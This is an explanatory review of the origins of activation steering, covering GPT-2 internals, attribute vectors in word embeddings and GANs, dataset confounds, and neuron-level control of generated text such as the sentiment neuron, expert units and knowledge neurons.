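# The origins of activation steering, from plug-and-play control to activation addition

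## How a language model computes text, and where it can be edited

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing what a neural network does by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same. In a language model, the edit usually adds a vector (a list of numbers), called a steering vector, to the activations at a chosen point. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) took this vector from the difference between a model's activations on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and named the method activation addition. Researchers had already been adding and subtracting directions in word embeddings and image generators for years, and in *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) had used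 gradients to push a language model's activations towards a chosen topic or sentiment.

All of these language-model methods rely on a few facts about the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because much of the early steering work used it. It comes in four sizes, from 124 million weights to about 1.5 billion (GPT-2-XL). OpenAI first reported the small and medium versions as having 117 and 345 million weights and later corrected these figures to 124 and 355 million, so older papers refer to a "345M" model.

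### One prompt, from text to next word

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Byte-pair encoding builds the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly adding the most common combination until the list is full. According to the explainer *Transformers explained again*, the most common two-character string is a space followed by "t". Frequent words get their own token, normally with the leading space included, while rare words are split into pieces. The prompt "I hate you because" becomes four tokens, and experimenters usually put a special start-of-text token in front, which makes five positions. GPT-2 can process up to 1,024 positions at once.

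Each token has a number in the vocabulary, which the model uses to look up a vector called the token's embedding. This vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in GPT-2-XL. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since "hate" in second place and "hate" in fourth place would otherwise have the same vector.

What follows is a stack of blocks, identical in structure but each with its own weights: twelve in the smallest model, as RStudio's *GPT-2 from scratch with torch* (2023) lays out, and 48 in GPT-2-XL. Papers on steering usually call a whole block a layer. Each contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its output to the vector already present at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. There is one stream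 per position, so the example prompt has five. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, and LN stands for a normalisation step explained below, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(LN(h′))

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the normalised stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "because", a head in GPT-2 compares that position's query with the key at the same position and at every earlier one. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head uses these weights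 to average the value vectors. If "hate" gets a weight of 0.6, its value vector makes up 60 per cent of the mixture for "because". A last matrix converts the mixture back to 1,600 entries, and the head adds the result to the stream.

The feed-forward part, also called an MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix that widens it, typically by a factor of four, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the wider vector, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to the stream's width. The entries of the wider vector are the layer's neurons, and GPT-2-XL has 6,400 of them per layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and feed-forward layers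 as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

Normalisation matters for steering because it makes a layer respond to the direction of the stream and hardly at all to its length. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, (3, 1, −1, −3) and (6, 2, −2, −6) both become roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). If a very long vector is added to the stream, the layer still receives an input of ordinary size, but the original content makes up only a small share of it. *NormFormer* (2021) lists GPT-2 among the models that normalise only the copy a layer reads, in the form x + Sublayer(LN(x)). In these models, the stream itself passes from layer to layer without rescaling.

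After the last layer, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and its output matrix is also its embedding matrix. Only the stream at the final position, "because", is used to predict the next token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If only three tokens were possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. An edit that raised the third logit from 0 to 2 would change them to about 42, 16 and 42 per cent. The model draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

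### Why adding a vector is possible at all

At any depth, the residual stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and layers exchange information by writing to it and reading from it. If an experimenter adds a vector just before a layer, the vector becomes another term in the sum, just like the previous layer's output. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Their detailed analysis covered only small models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, but the sum is exact for a transformer of this design at any size.

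The residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read and write it, and get the same model. So there is no strong reason to expect a single entry, such as entry 412, to stand for anything in particular. If the stream encodes a property such as sentiment in a simple way, the natural candidate is a direction, a particular pattern across many entries, which is why most steering methods look for directions to add. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that shifts a behaviour may not capture everything the model encodes about it.

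The architecture permits this edit, but only experiments can show whether the resulting text is readable. Although contributions to the stream add linearly, softmax and the feed-forward layers are nonlinear, and the model was never trained on sums of activations from unrelated prompts. Turner and colleagues reported being surprised that such sums work.

### The key-value cache

Generating text token by token would be wasteful if the model recomputed the whole passage each time. It has no need to. Since heads look only backwards, the keys and values at earlier positions do not change when a new token arrives. Software therefore stores them, for every layer, in a key-value cache. In the notation of Dathathri and colleagues, with H for the cache, x for the newest token and o for the vector that gives the next logits, one step of generation is

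o(t+1), H(t+1) = LM(x(t), H(t))

The text before x(t) affects future predictions only through the cache H. In GPT-2-XL, the cache holds two vectors of 1,600 entries per layer for each token, or about 154,000 numbers per token. Changing these numbers changes how the model continues a passage without changing the visible words. Dathathri and colleagues edit only the cache, and describe such changes as gradual reinterpretations of the past. Newer models compress the cache or share parts of it between heads, but they use the same principle.

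### Gradients, probes and perplexity

A gradient lists, for each number that a chosen score depends on, how fast the score would rise if that number increased slightly. Moving the numbers a small step along the gradient raises the score more than a step of the same size in any other direction.

The computation described so far, from tokens to probabilities, is a forward pass. A backward pass starts from a score at the output and works back through the layers to compute the score's gradient. Training uses backward passes to adjust the weights, but they can also compute the gradient with respect to activations while the weights stay fixed. A backward pass takes more memory than generating text because the intermediate results of the forward pass must be kept.

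A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might run GPT-2 on a few hundred positive and negative film reviews, record the stream h at one layer, and fit a vector w and a number b so that w·h + b is above zero for the positive reviews and below zero for the negative ones. The fitted w is a direction, and some methods use it for steering. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, it doesn't show whether the model uses that information to produce text. Testing that requires an intervention. Turner and colleagues therefore argue that steering gives stronger evidence than probing, because if adding a direction changes the output as predicted, the direction has a causal role, at least on the prompts they examined.

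Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is calculated by averaging the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens, reversing the sign and raising e to the result. For three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given each token a probability of 1/4. If a steering vector raises the second probability to 1/2, perplexity drops to about 3.2, and the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity is 0.79.

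Researchers use perplexity in two ways. Dathathri and colleagues use a separate model to score the text that the steered model wrote, as a proxy for fluency. Turner and colleagues, in their GPT-2 experiments, use the steered model to score sentences that people wrote, to test whether steering damaged its predictions. Neither score fully measures quality. Repetitive text can have very low perplexity, and Dathathri and colleagues use a separate test to discard repetitive samples.

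### Four ways to change the output

One way to make a language model write more cheerfully is to fine-tune it, which means continuing to train its weights on chosen examples or against a reward. Fine-tuning is the most flexible option; Turner and colleagues doubt that editing activations could teach a model a new skill. But it is expensive, and each new property may require another round of training. Dathathri and colleagues cite CTRL, a 1.6-billion-weight model that its developers trained with more than 50 control codes for different kinds of text. The results were good, but the developers had to choose the codes before training.

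Rewriting the prompt takes almost no effort and requires no access to the model's internals. But a prompt takes up part of the text the model can process, and its strength is hard to adjust because each word can only be included or left out.

A third option is to reweight the output probabilities without changing the model's computation, for instance by raising the probability of every word on a list about science. Dathathri and colleagues tested this approach, which they call weighted decoding, as a baseline, and they cite earlier findings that it is hard to control and often makes the text less fluent. The reweighting happens after the last layer, so the model can't do any more computation in that step to fit the favoured word to its surroundings.

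Activation steering changes a model's internal activations after the prompt is entered and before the output probabilities are computed. If the edit is made at a middle layer, the remaining layers process the altered activations. The experimenter can vary the strength of the edit continuously. The method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces generally do not offer.

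These options overlap. Prompts and fine-tuning also change activations, though indirectly. "Soft prompts", which replace the embeddings of a prompt with vectors found by training, fall between prompting and steering, and Turner and colleagues put them in a separate category. Adding a constant vector at every position has the same effect as a constant term in the weights, and Turner and colleagues refer to "virtual bias terms". They classify *Plug and Play Language Models* under weight changes in their prose but under activation changes in their table. The table is correct, since the method leaves the weights unchanged.

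### Four questions for comparing methods

Steering methods differ from one another at least as much as steering differs from prompting, and four questions bring out most of the differences.

A method might edit a vector in an image generator's latent space (the internal vectors from which it produces a picture), a single neuron, the key-value cache or the residual stream. To describe an edit to the residual stream, one also has to give the layer and the positions.

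Turner and colleagues sort earlier work largely by where the direction comes from. They separate vectors found by a gradient-based search from vectors computed directly as a difference between prompts. A direction can also come from a probe's weights or from an average over many labelled examples. Much of the later argument about what was new in 2023 depends on how the direction was obtained.

Some methods compute a vector once and reuse it for any prompt. *Plug and Play Language Models* instead computes a new edit for every generated token, using three to ten gradient updates each time.

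Steering methods can require backward passes, labelled examples and time to search for a suitable layer and strength. They can also damage the text. Researchers may measure this damage by perplexity, by human ratings or not at all, so results from different papers are often hard to compare.

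## Attribute directions in word embeddings and image generators

An attribute direction is a direction in a network's latent or activation space along which one recognisable property of the output changes. If x is the original vector and v is the direction, the edit is

x′ = x + αv

where the number α sets the strength. A positive α adds the property and a negative α removes it. Ideally nothing else changes, so a face gains a smile but keeps its age, hair and background. Adding a steering vector to a language model's residual stream follows the same equation. Between 2013 and 2020, researchers working on word embeddings and image generators developed several ways of finding v, and they also ran into many of the problems that later affected language models.

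### Word analogies

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied word embeddings from a recurrent network, a language model that reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. They trained it only to predict the next word, on 320 million words of broadcast news. Pairs of words with the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars". In their best-known example, king − man + woman gives a vector very close to queen.

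To answer a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", they scaled all vectors to length one and computed

y = x_b − x_a + x_c

Usually no word's vector equals y exactly, so they chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to y. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

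Mikolov and colleagues' main test had 8,000 grammar questions, such as "year is to years as law is to what?" Accuracy with the best embeddings, which had 1,600 entries per word, was 39.6 per cent overall, ranging from 62.2 per cent for verbs to 23.9 per cent for adjectives. Guessing would get a small fraction of one per cent right, and latent semantic analysis, an older way of building word vectors, reached 16.5 per cent at most. The king and queen example isn't part of this score. To test relations of meaning, they ranked word pairs from an existing test by how well they fitted a relation, which is easier than finding the answer in a vocabulary of 82,000 words.

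Critics later objected to how analogy tests pick the answer. Test software usually excludes the three words in the question from the search, which can decide the result. Suppose y is at an angle of 20 degrees to "king" and 30 degrees to "queen". A search of the whole vocabulary returns "king". If the software skips "king", it returns "queen" and counts a success, even though the offset moved the vector only part of the way. The formula that Mikolov and colleagues printed doesn't exclude these words, but the objection applies to many later demonstrations of the same arithmetic. It weakens the evidence in cases where the answer was already a close neighbour of a word in the question, as "laws" is of "law", though the offsets may still point in the right direction.

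Image generators avoid this problem because the network produces an image from the exact vector it receives, so anyone can see when an edit falls short.

### From three examples to a whole dataset

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, z, into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. After training, the generator alone can make new images from new random values of z.

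Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied the word arithmetic to z, which had 100 entries in their model. They took vectors that produced men with glasses, subtracted vectors for men without glasses and added vectors for women without glasses. The generator produced images of women with glasses. The results were unstable with one image per concept but consistent when they averaged z over three. The same arithmetic on the pixels gave a noisy overlap of faces. They also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, and it reliably rotated other faces. Their evidence is a set of pictures, and they give no count of how often the arithmetic failed.

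In a separate experiment, they edited the generator's internal activations. They drew boxes around 52 windows in generated bedrooms and trained a classifier to predict which activations in a late layer corresponded to a window. They then switched off the 200 feature maps (grids of activations, each produced by one learned filter) that had positive weights in the classifier. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows, often replacing them with doors or mirrors, and image quality dropped somewhat.

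A plain GAN can't edit an existing photograph because it has no means of finding the z that would produce it. A variational autoencoder can, since it has an encoder that turns images into latent vectors as well as a decoder that turns them back. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, combined the two designs and trained the result on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses" and "pale skin". They trained the model on the images alone and used the labels only afterwards, to compute directions. For each attribute, they encoded all the images and subtracted one average from the other:

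v = (1/n₁) Σ z_i − (1/n₀) Σ z_j

The first sum covers the n₁ images with the attribute, and the second covers the n₀ images without it. The result is the mean-difference vector, which requires no optimisation once the model is trained.

Averaging works because many properties of the images are unrelated to the attribute. If people with and without glasses stand in front of similar backgrounds, both averages contain about the same background, and subtracting one from the other removes it. Random differences between the averages shrink with the square root of the number of images, so using a hundred times as many images reduces them to about a tenth. This is probably why single examples worked badly for Radford and colleagues.

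Using more images does not remove a systematic difference between the groups. Larsen and colleagues expected trouble with attributes that usually occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. In their edited faces, having a moustache was hard to separate from being a man, and they attributed this to correlations in the dataset.

### The smile vector and the confound

In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) applied the same formula to smiles and set up an online service that added or removed smiles in photographs. He noticed that removing a smile also made a face look more male. In CelebA, women smile more often than men, so the average smiling face is more female than the average unsmiling one.

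A small invented example shows how this gets into the vector. Suppose the latent space has only two entries: the first is 1 for a smile and 0 for none, and the second is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Of 100 smiling faces, 80 are women. Of 100 unsmiling faces, 20 are women. The averages are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), so the smile vector is

v = (1, 0.8) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.6)

Adding the smile vector to an unsmiling man at (0, 0) gives (1, 0.6). He now smiles, but his second entry has also moved more than halfway towards the value for women. Lowering α doesn't solve this, because it weakens the smile and the gender change in the same proportion.

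White corrected this by repeating images to balance the data. In the example, each smiling man and each unsmiling woman would count four times. Both groups would then be half women, with averages of (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and their difference would be (1, 0), which represents only the smile.

The real imbalance in CelebA was much milder than in the example. Smiling men made up 17 per cent of the images, unsmiling men 25 per cent, smiling women 31 per cent and unsmiling women 27 per cent, so women were about 65 per cent of the smiling faces and 52 per cent of the others. In the coordinates of the example, the second entry of the smile vector would be only 0.13. White could still see the effect in the edited pictures, and balancing the data removed it. He used the same method to separate smiling from having an open mouth, attributes that are both present or both absent in 76 per cent of the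 images.

Balancing only works for properties that someone has labelled. White also tried to sharpen blurry images by subtracting a "blur" vector, but the images became brighter. He concluded that the people who labelled CelebA had been more likely to call dark images blurry. CelebA has no brightness label, so he couldn't balance the groups for brightness. Instead, he put a large set of images through a blur filter, encoded the originals and the blurred copies, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. Because each image and its copy differed only in blur, the resulting vector sharpened pictures without brightening them. Contrast pairs of prompts are based on similar reasoning, although two prompts rarely match as closely as a photograph and its blurred copy.

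White also tested his attribute vectors as simple probes, scoring new faces for an attribute by taking the dot product of its vector with each face's latent vector. Averaged over the 40 attributes, accuracy was 86 per cent with a variational autoencoder and 84 per cent with a GAN-based model. These averages somewhat overstate how well the probes work, because many of the attributes are rare. A classifier that always answered "no" would be right about baldness most of the time. For smiling, where the groups are nearly equal in size, accuracy was 87 per cent with the autoencoder and only 68 per cent with the GAN-based model.

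### Editing the activations of a classifier

The latent spaces described so far belonged to image generators. *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues, 2016) showed that a mean difference also works on the activations of a network that can't generate images. The paper used VGG-19, which other researchers had trained to classify photographs by the objects in them. The method joined VGG-19's activations from three layers into one long vector, φ(x), and edited that vector.

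To add a moustache to a photograph x, "Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes" collected 100 similar faces with moustaches and 100 without, averaged their VGG-19 activations φ over each group, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction w. The target for the edited photograph was φ(x) + αw, where α set the strength of the edit. VGG-19 cannot convert activations back to pixels, so the method used gradient descent to search for an image whose activations were close to the target, with a penalty that kept the image smooth. Computing w needed no gradients, but rendering the result took about 20 seconds for a 200 by 200 pixel image and five minutes for a 1280 by 960 one.

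"Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes" compared its method with the model of Larsen and colleagues on six changes to 38 photographs of men. Paid raters, asked which version better showed the attribute while preserving the person's identity, preferred deep feature interpolation by 12 to 1 overall. The ratios ranged from 4.6 to 1 for ageing to 38 to 1 for glasses. This is better evidence than selected examples, although it covers only men's faces and one competing model.

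Upchurch and colleagues warned that if all the faces with the attribute belonged to older people, w would make the subject older too. Choosing faces similar to the photograph reduces this risk but requires computing a new w for every photograph. The number of faces also mattered. The new parts of the face didn't match the rest when there were too few, and when there were too many, the groups contained faces turned both left and right, so their average produced a nose with two tips.

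The method also needed the faces to be aligned. If moustaches appear in different places in the images, no fixed set of activations corresponds to "moustache", and averaging blurs the moustache out.

### Other ways of finding a direction

Later work on GANs replaced the difference of means with other procedures. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, which uses the boundary of a classifier. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear support vector machine on the latent vectors of 70 per cent of them. The classifier finds a flat boundary between the two groups. The attribute direction n is the unit vector perpendicular to this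 boundary, and adding αn to a face's latent vector z gives the edited vector z + αn.

The boundaries correctly classified over 95 per cent of the held-out extreme faces, but only 75 per cent (age) to 90 per cent (pose) of all the faces. Some of this drop may come from the scoring network, which was unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged people. The edits worked near the boundary, but beyond about five units from it, the face stopped looking like the same person. A randomly drawn z would almost never fall that far from the boundary.

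The confound appeared here as an angle between directions. The cosine similarity was 0.49 between age and gender and 0.52 between gender and glasses, while smiling was nearly at right angles to everything else. To make a face older without making it more male, Shen and colleagues removed the shared part:

n_new = n_age − (n_age · n_gender) n_gender

When the dot product is 0.49, subtracting 0.49 times the gender direction leaves a new direction with no gender component. This correction changes the vector after it has been computed, whereas White changed the data beforehand. But right angles between two directions don't guarantee that their effects are separate. In StyleGAN, a more advanced generator, the age direction added glasses even though it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction, so subtracting the glasses direction removes almost nothing.

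In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found attribute directions without labels. They applied principal component analysis to a large sample of latent vectors. The analysis finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They moved along each component, looked at the resulting pictures and named the useful components. In a model that generates pictures of cats, they held the first eight components fixed and varied the other 504. The cat's pose stayed roughly the same while its appearance changed. Holding eight random directions fixed had no such distinct effect.

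A single component can combine attributes that people would describe separately. In a model of faces, one of the largest components changed both head rotation and gender. In a model of cars, making a car sportier also put it on an open road, probably because advertising photographs show sports cars that way. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (2023), Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan confirmed that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled, and got cleaner ones from independent component analysis, a related technique. The method could also be slow. For BigGAN, a large generator covering many kinds of object, Härkönen and colleagues had to find the components in an internal layer and then fit matching directions in z, a step that could take a day according to *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020).

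Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, instead searched for a direction that reproduced a known change to the image. They called the result a walk in latent space. Suppose the wanted change is zooming in. Ordinary image software can enlarge any generated picture G(z) by a chosen amount α, and this gives a target. Gradient descent then looks for the vector w that makes G(z + αw) as close as possible to the target, averaged over many values of z and α:

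w* = argmin E[ L( G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α) ) ]

Here L measures the difference between two images, E is the average, and argmin gives the w that makes that average smallest. The generator's weights stay fixed. Jahanian and colleagues also trained a small network to choose a new direction at each step, and found that this worked no better than moving in a straight line. Training the generator seems to have made these changes roughly linear, though no one designed it to. Jahanian and colleagues took the word "steerable" from steerable filters, a 1991 image-processing technique.

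They mainly wanted to know how far one could steer. A direction that turned red sports cars blue had little effect on fire engines, nearly all of which are red in photographs. They could move an object's typical centre from the middle of the picture to between 0.3 and 0.7 of the picture's width or height, but vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels produced unrealistic images. They concluded that how much an attribute can be changed is roughly proportional to how much it varies in the training data. Adding edited images to the generator's training extended the range.

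### What carried over to language models

Gabriel Goh's essay *Decoding the Thought Vector* (2017) was an early attempt to extend this kind of analysis to networks that produce text. Each way of finding v has a counterpart in language models. Activation addition, for example, uses the mean difference method with only one pair of prompts, subtracting the activations for one from those for the other. The same confound also occurs in language models. If the positive reviews in a set of film reviews are also longer or more formal than the negative ones, a sentiment vector computed from them will probably change length or formality as well.

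The main difference is where the vector is added. A basic GAN has a single latent input, which the user sets once per picture. StyleGAN feeds a latent vector into every layer, and Härkönen and colleagues modified BigGAN so that they could edit its layers separately. When they applied the component that mixed rotation and gender to only the first three layers of StyleGAN2, the rotation was much purer. In a transformer, the user also chooses the position. GPT-2-XL processes a prompt of five positions through 48 layers, which gives 240 places to add a vector before the model generates any text, and each new token adds another 48.

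Positions also make averaging harder. Software can align faces so that every mouth is in the same place, but two sentences with the same sentiment may express it in different words at different points. An experimenter who averages activations over many texts has to either choose which position to read in each text or average over all positions.

We also have less reason to expect a language model to work well with the edited vector. The designers of a GAN choose the distribution of z, usually a Gaussian, and train the generator on random draws from it, so a moderate change to z normally gives another z that the generator can handle. Nobody chooses the distribution of the residual stream in advance, so there is no similar assurance that a language model can handle an edit there.

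## Controlling generated text through individual neurons

The smallest edit to a language model's activations changes a single number. To control text this way, an experimenter looks for a neuron whose activation tracks some property, such as whether a review is favourable, then holds that activation at a set value or shifts it while the model generates text. If the neuron influences the output and doesn't just reflect the input, the text should take on the property.

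### Adding, clamping and scaling

Let a be the list of neuron activations in one layer, and let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Raising neuron i by an amount δ gives

a′ = a + δe_i

so shifting one neuron is the same as adding a steering vector with a single non-zero entry. If four neurons have activations (0.2, 1.5, 0, 0.7), raising the third by 2 means adding (0, 0, 2, 0).

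Most neuron experiments used clamping instead, which sets the neuron to a fixed value c whatever the input. This can also be written as an addition:

a′ = a + (c − a_i)e_i

When a neuron is clamped to a fixed value, the amount added depends on its current activation. Clamping it to 3 adds 3 if it was at 0, adds 0.5 if it was at 2.5, and subtracts 1 if it was at 4. Clamping guarantees the final value but erases any variation in the neuron from word to word, which adding a constant would preserve. A few methods scale the activation instead, for example by doubling it, which has no effect on a neuron at zero.

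In a transformer, changing a feed-forward neuron also changes the residual stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum over its neurons:

FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Here m_i is the activation of neuron i, and v_i is a fixed vector from the layer's second matrix, with the same dimension as the stream. Raising m_i by δ adds δv_i to the stream. Since v_i usually has non-zero entries throughout, the edit affects the next layer in the same way as an ordinary steering vector. But the experimenter can only choose among the neuron directions learned in training.

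### Neurons that track a property

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the best-known example, the "sentiment neuron", in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford had also led the earlier work on arithmetic with generated faces. They trained a recurrent network only to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, in which gates control how much of the earlier text the network keeps, with a single layer of 4,096 units. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

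To test what the network had learned, they fitted linear classifiers to the values of the 4,096 units at the end of a text, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. One unit stood out among those that contributed most. On film reviews from the website IMDB, its values formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A classifier that only compared this unit with a threshold was right 92.30 per cent of the time, nearly matching the 92.88 per cent reached by a classifier that used all the units.

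They then generated reviews with the unit clamped to 1 or −1 at every step. The positive samples were mostly enthusiastic. The negative samples all contained complaints, but some also had favourable sentences, and one began "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suspected that this happened because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data. They printed random samples but did not score them, so the size of the effect is unknown. The 92.30 per cent measures only how well the unit detects sentiment. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) later used the same method to control the sentiment of fake reviews.

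It is unclear why one unit carries so much of the sentiment. Radford and colleagues suggested that sentiment is especially useful for predicting the rest of a review. They also suggested that the LSTM's gates play a role, because they act on each unit separately and may make the network more likely to store a property in one unit. The argument about gates extends to feed-forward neurons in a transformer, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. It doesn't extend to entries of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

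Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often changing a neuron's activation changed the translation as intended. They trained LSTM translation systems on United Nations documents, with 500 neurons in each layer. To find a neuron that tracked tense, they fitted a simple statistical model to each neuron in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Each model predicted from the neuron's activation at a source word whether the corresponding word in the translation was in the past or the present tense. They then replaced the most predictive neuron's activation at the words whose tense they wanted to change. The new value depended on the neuron's average activation for each tense and on an adjustable strength.

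In an English–Spanish system, this one neuron changed the past to the present for 67 per cent of 1,225 words, and the present to the past for 49 per cent. Most of the words that failed to change to the present still lost the past tense. At the best setting for tense, translation quality fell by about 2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Number and gender were harder to control. Using five neurons, the success rate was 37 per cent for singular and plural and 21 per cent for grammatical gender. Adding more neurons didn't help with gender. Bau and colleagues suggested that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense.

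The selected examples also show that clamping can push a neuron far outside its normal range. An LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1, but changing the tense of one sentence required setting a neuron to −20 in French and −50 in Chinese. The rest of the network had never received such values in training, but it still produced a usable sentence. In another example, setting a neuron for grammatical number to a high value turned "The interested parties" into "Gran útil", roughly "great useful".

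Suau and colleagues at Apple looked for "expert units" in transformers in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020), and *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021) developed the method further. They define a concept by two sets of 100 to 1,000 sentences each, one with the concept and one without it. For each unit, they record the highest activation in every sentence and rank the sentences by it. The unit's score is its average precision, which is 1 if all the sentences with the concept rank above all those without it. This takes only forward passes, and they estimated that finding the best units for one concept took about 37 seconds on a graphics processor.

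To produce text about the concept, they clamp the k highest-scoring units to their average activation over the sentences that contain it. (The 2020 version used the median.) The strength of the edit therefore depends on how many units they clamp. With the concept "bird" and the opening "Once upon a time", GPT-2-large wrote nothing about birds when they clamped 40 units, mentioned house sparrows at 60, and kept repeating the word "bird" at 200, which is 0.048 per cent of the 414,720 units they examined. The sentence sets can also separate two meanings of one word. Clamping the units for "lead" as a metal produced text about nickel and zinc, while clamping those for a lead in a race produced text about finishing on the podium.

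Their main quantitative test concerned gender bias. They gave GPT-2-medium 1,037 openings such as "The nurse said that" and increased k until "she" or "her" was as likely to follow as "he" or "his". This took a median of about 15 units for the concept "woman" and about 4 for "man". The resulting text had a median perplexity of 69.5 for "woman" and 64.6 for "man". FUDGE, which adjusts the output probabilities with a separately trained classifier, had perplexities of 85.4 and 83.3 at the same balance. The word-list version of *Plug and Play Language Models*, which uses gradients, had perplexities of 288 and 262.

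This comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two methods. Each received a one-word list, "woman" or "man", while the expert units came from hundreds of example sentences. Suau and colleagues acknowledged that longer lists might have improved the results of both methods. They also checked their ranking on two openings, where the top 30 units worked better than 30 random ones or the lower-ranked groups they tried. But some groups had more effect than groups ranked above them, so a unit's score only partly predicts its influence.

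In 2019, the word-list version of *Plug and Play Language Models* controlled an existing language model without further training or extra parameters. Suau and colleagues believed in 2020 that they were the first to do this, but their later paper lists that version as the only other method with this advantage. Radford and colleagues had clamped the sentiment neuron even earlier, though in a model they had trained themselves.

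### Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

A neuron can detect a property without having much influence on what the model writes. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, therefore selected neurons by their contribution to the output. They studied BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words and doesn't continue a text. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave each feed-forward neuron a score:

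score(i) = a_i ∫₀¹ P′(αa_i) dα

Here a_i is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its gradient. In practice, they raised the activation from 0 to a_i in 20 steps and averaged the gradients. Because only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(a_i) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

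A neuron might score highly on one prompt because of the prompt's wording rather than the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues repeated the procedure with about nine phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. Setting their activations to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17 per cent. When neurons were chosen by the size of their activation instead, zeroing and doubling lowered the probability by 1.47 and 1.27 per cent respectively.

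The result for doubling is more informative than the result for switching neurons off, because the score already estimates the effect of switching them off, so high-scoring neurons should reduce the probability. The reduction is relative, so a probability of 0.50 falls to about 0.35. Much of the information must therefore be available elsewhere in the network. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) later questioned whether such neurons hold knowledge.

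Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts permanently by editing the vectors v_i of these neurons. The new answer became BERT's top choice in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But this editing changes the model's weights, so it is not activation steering.

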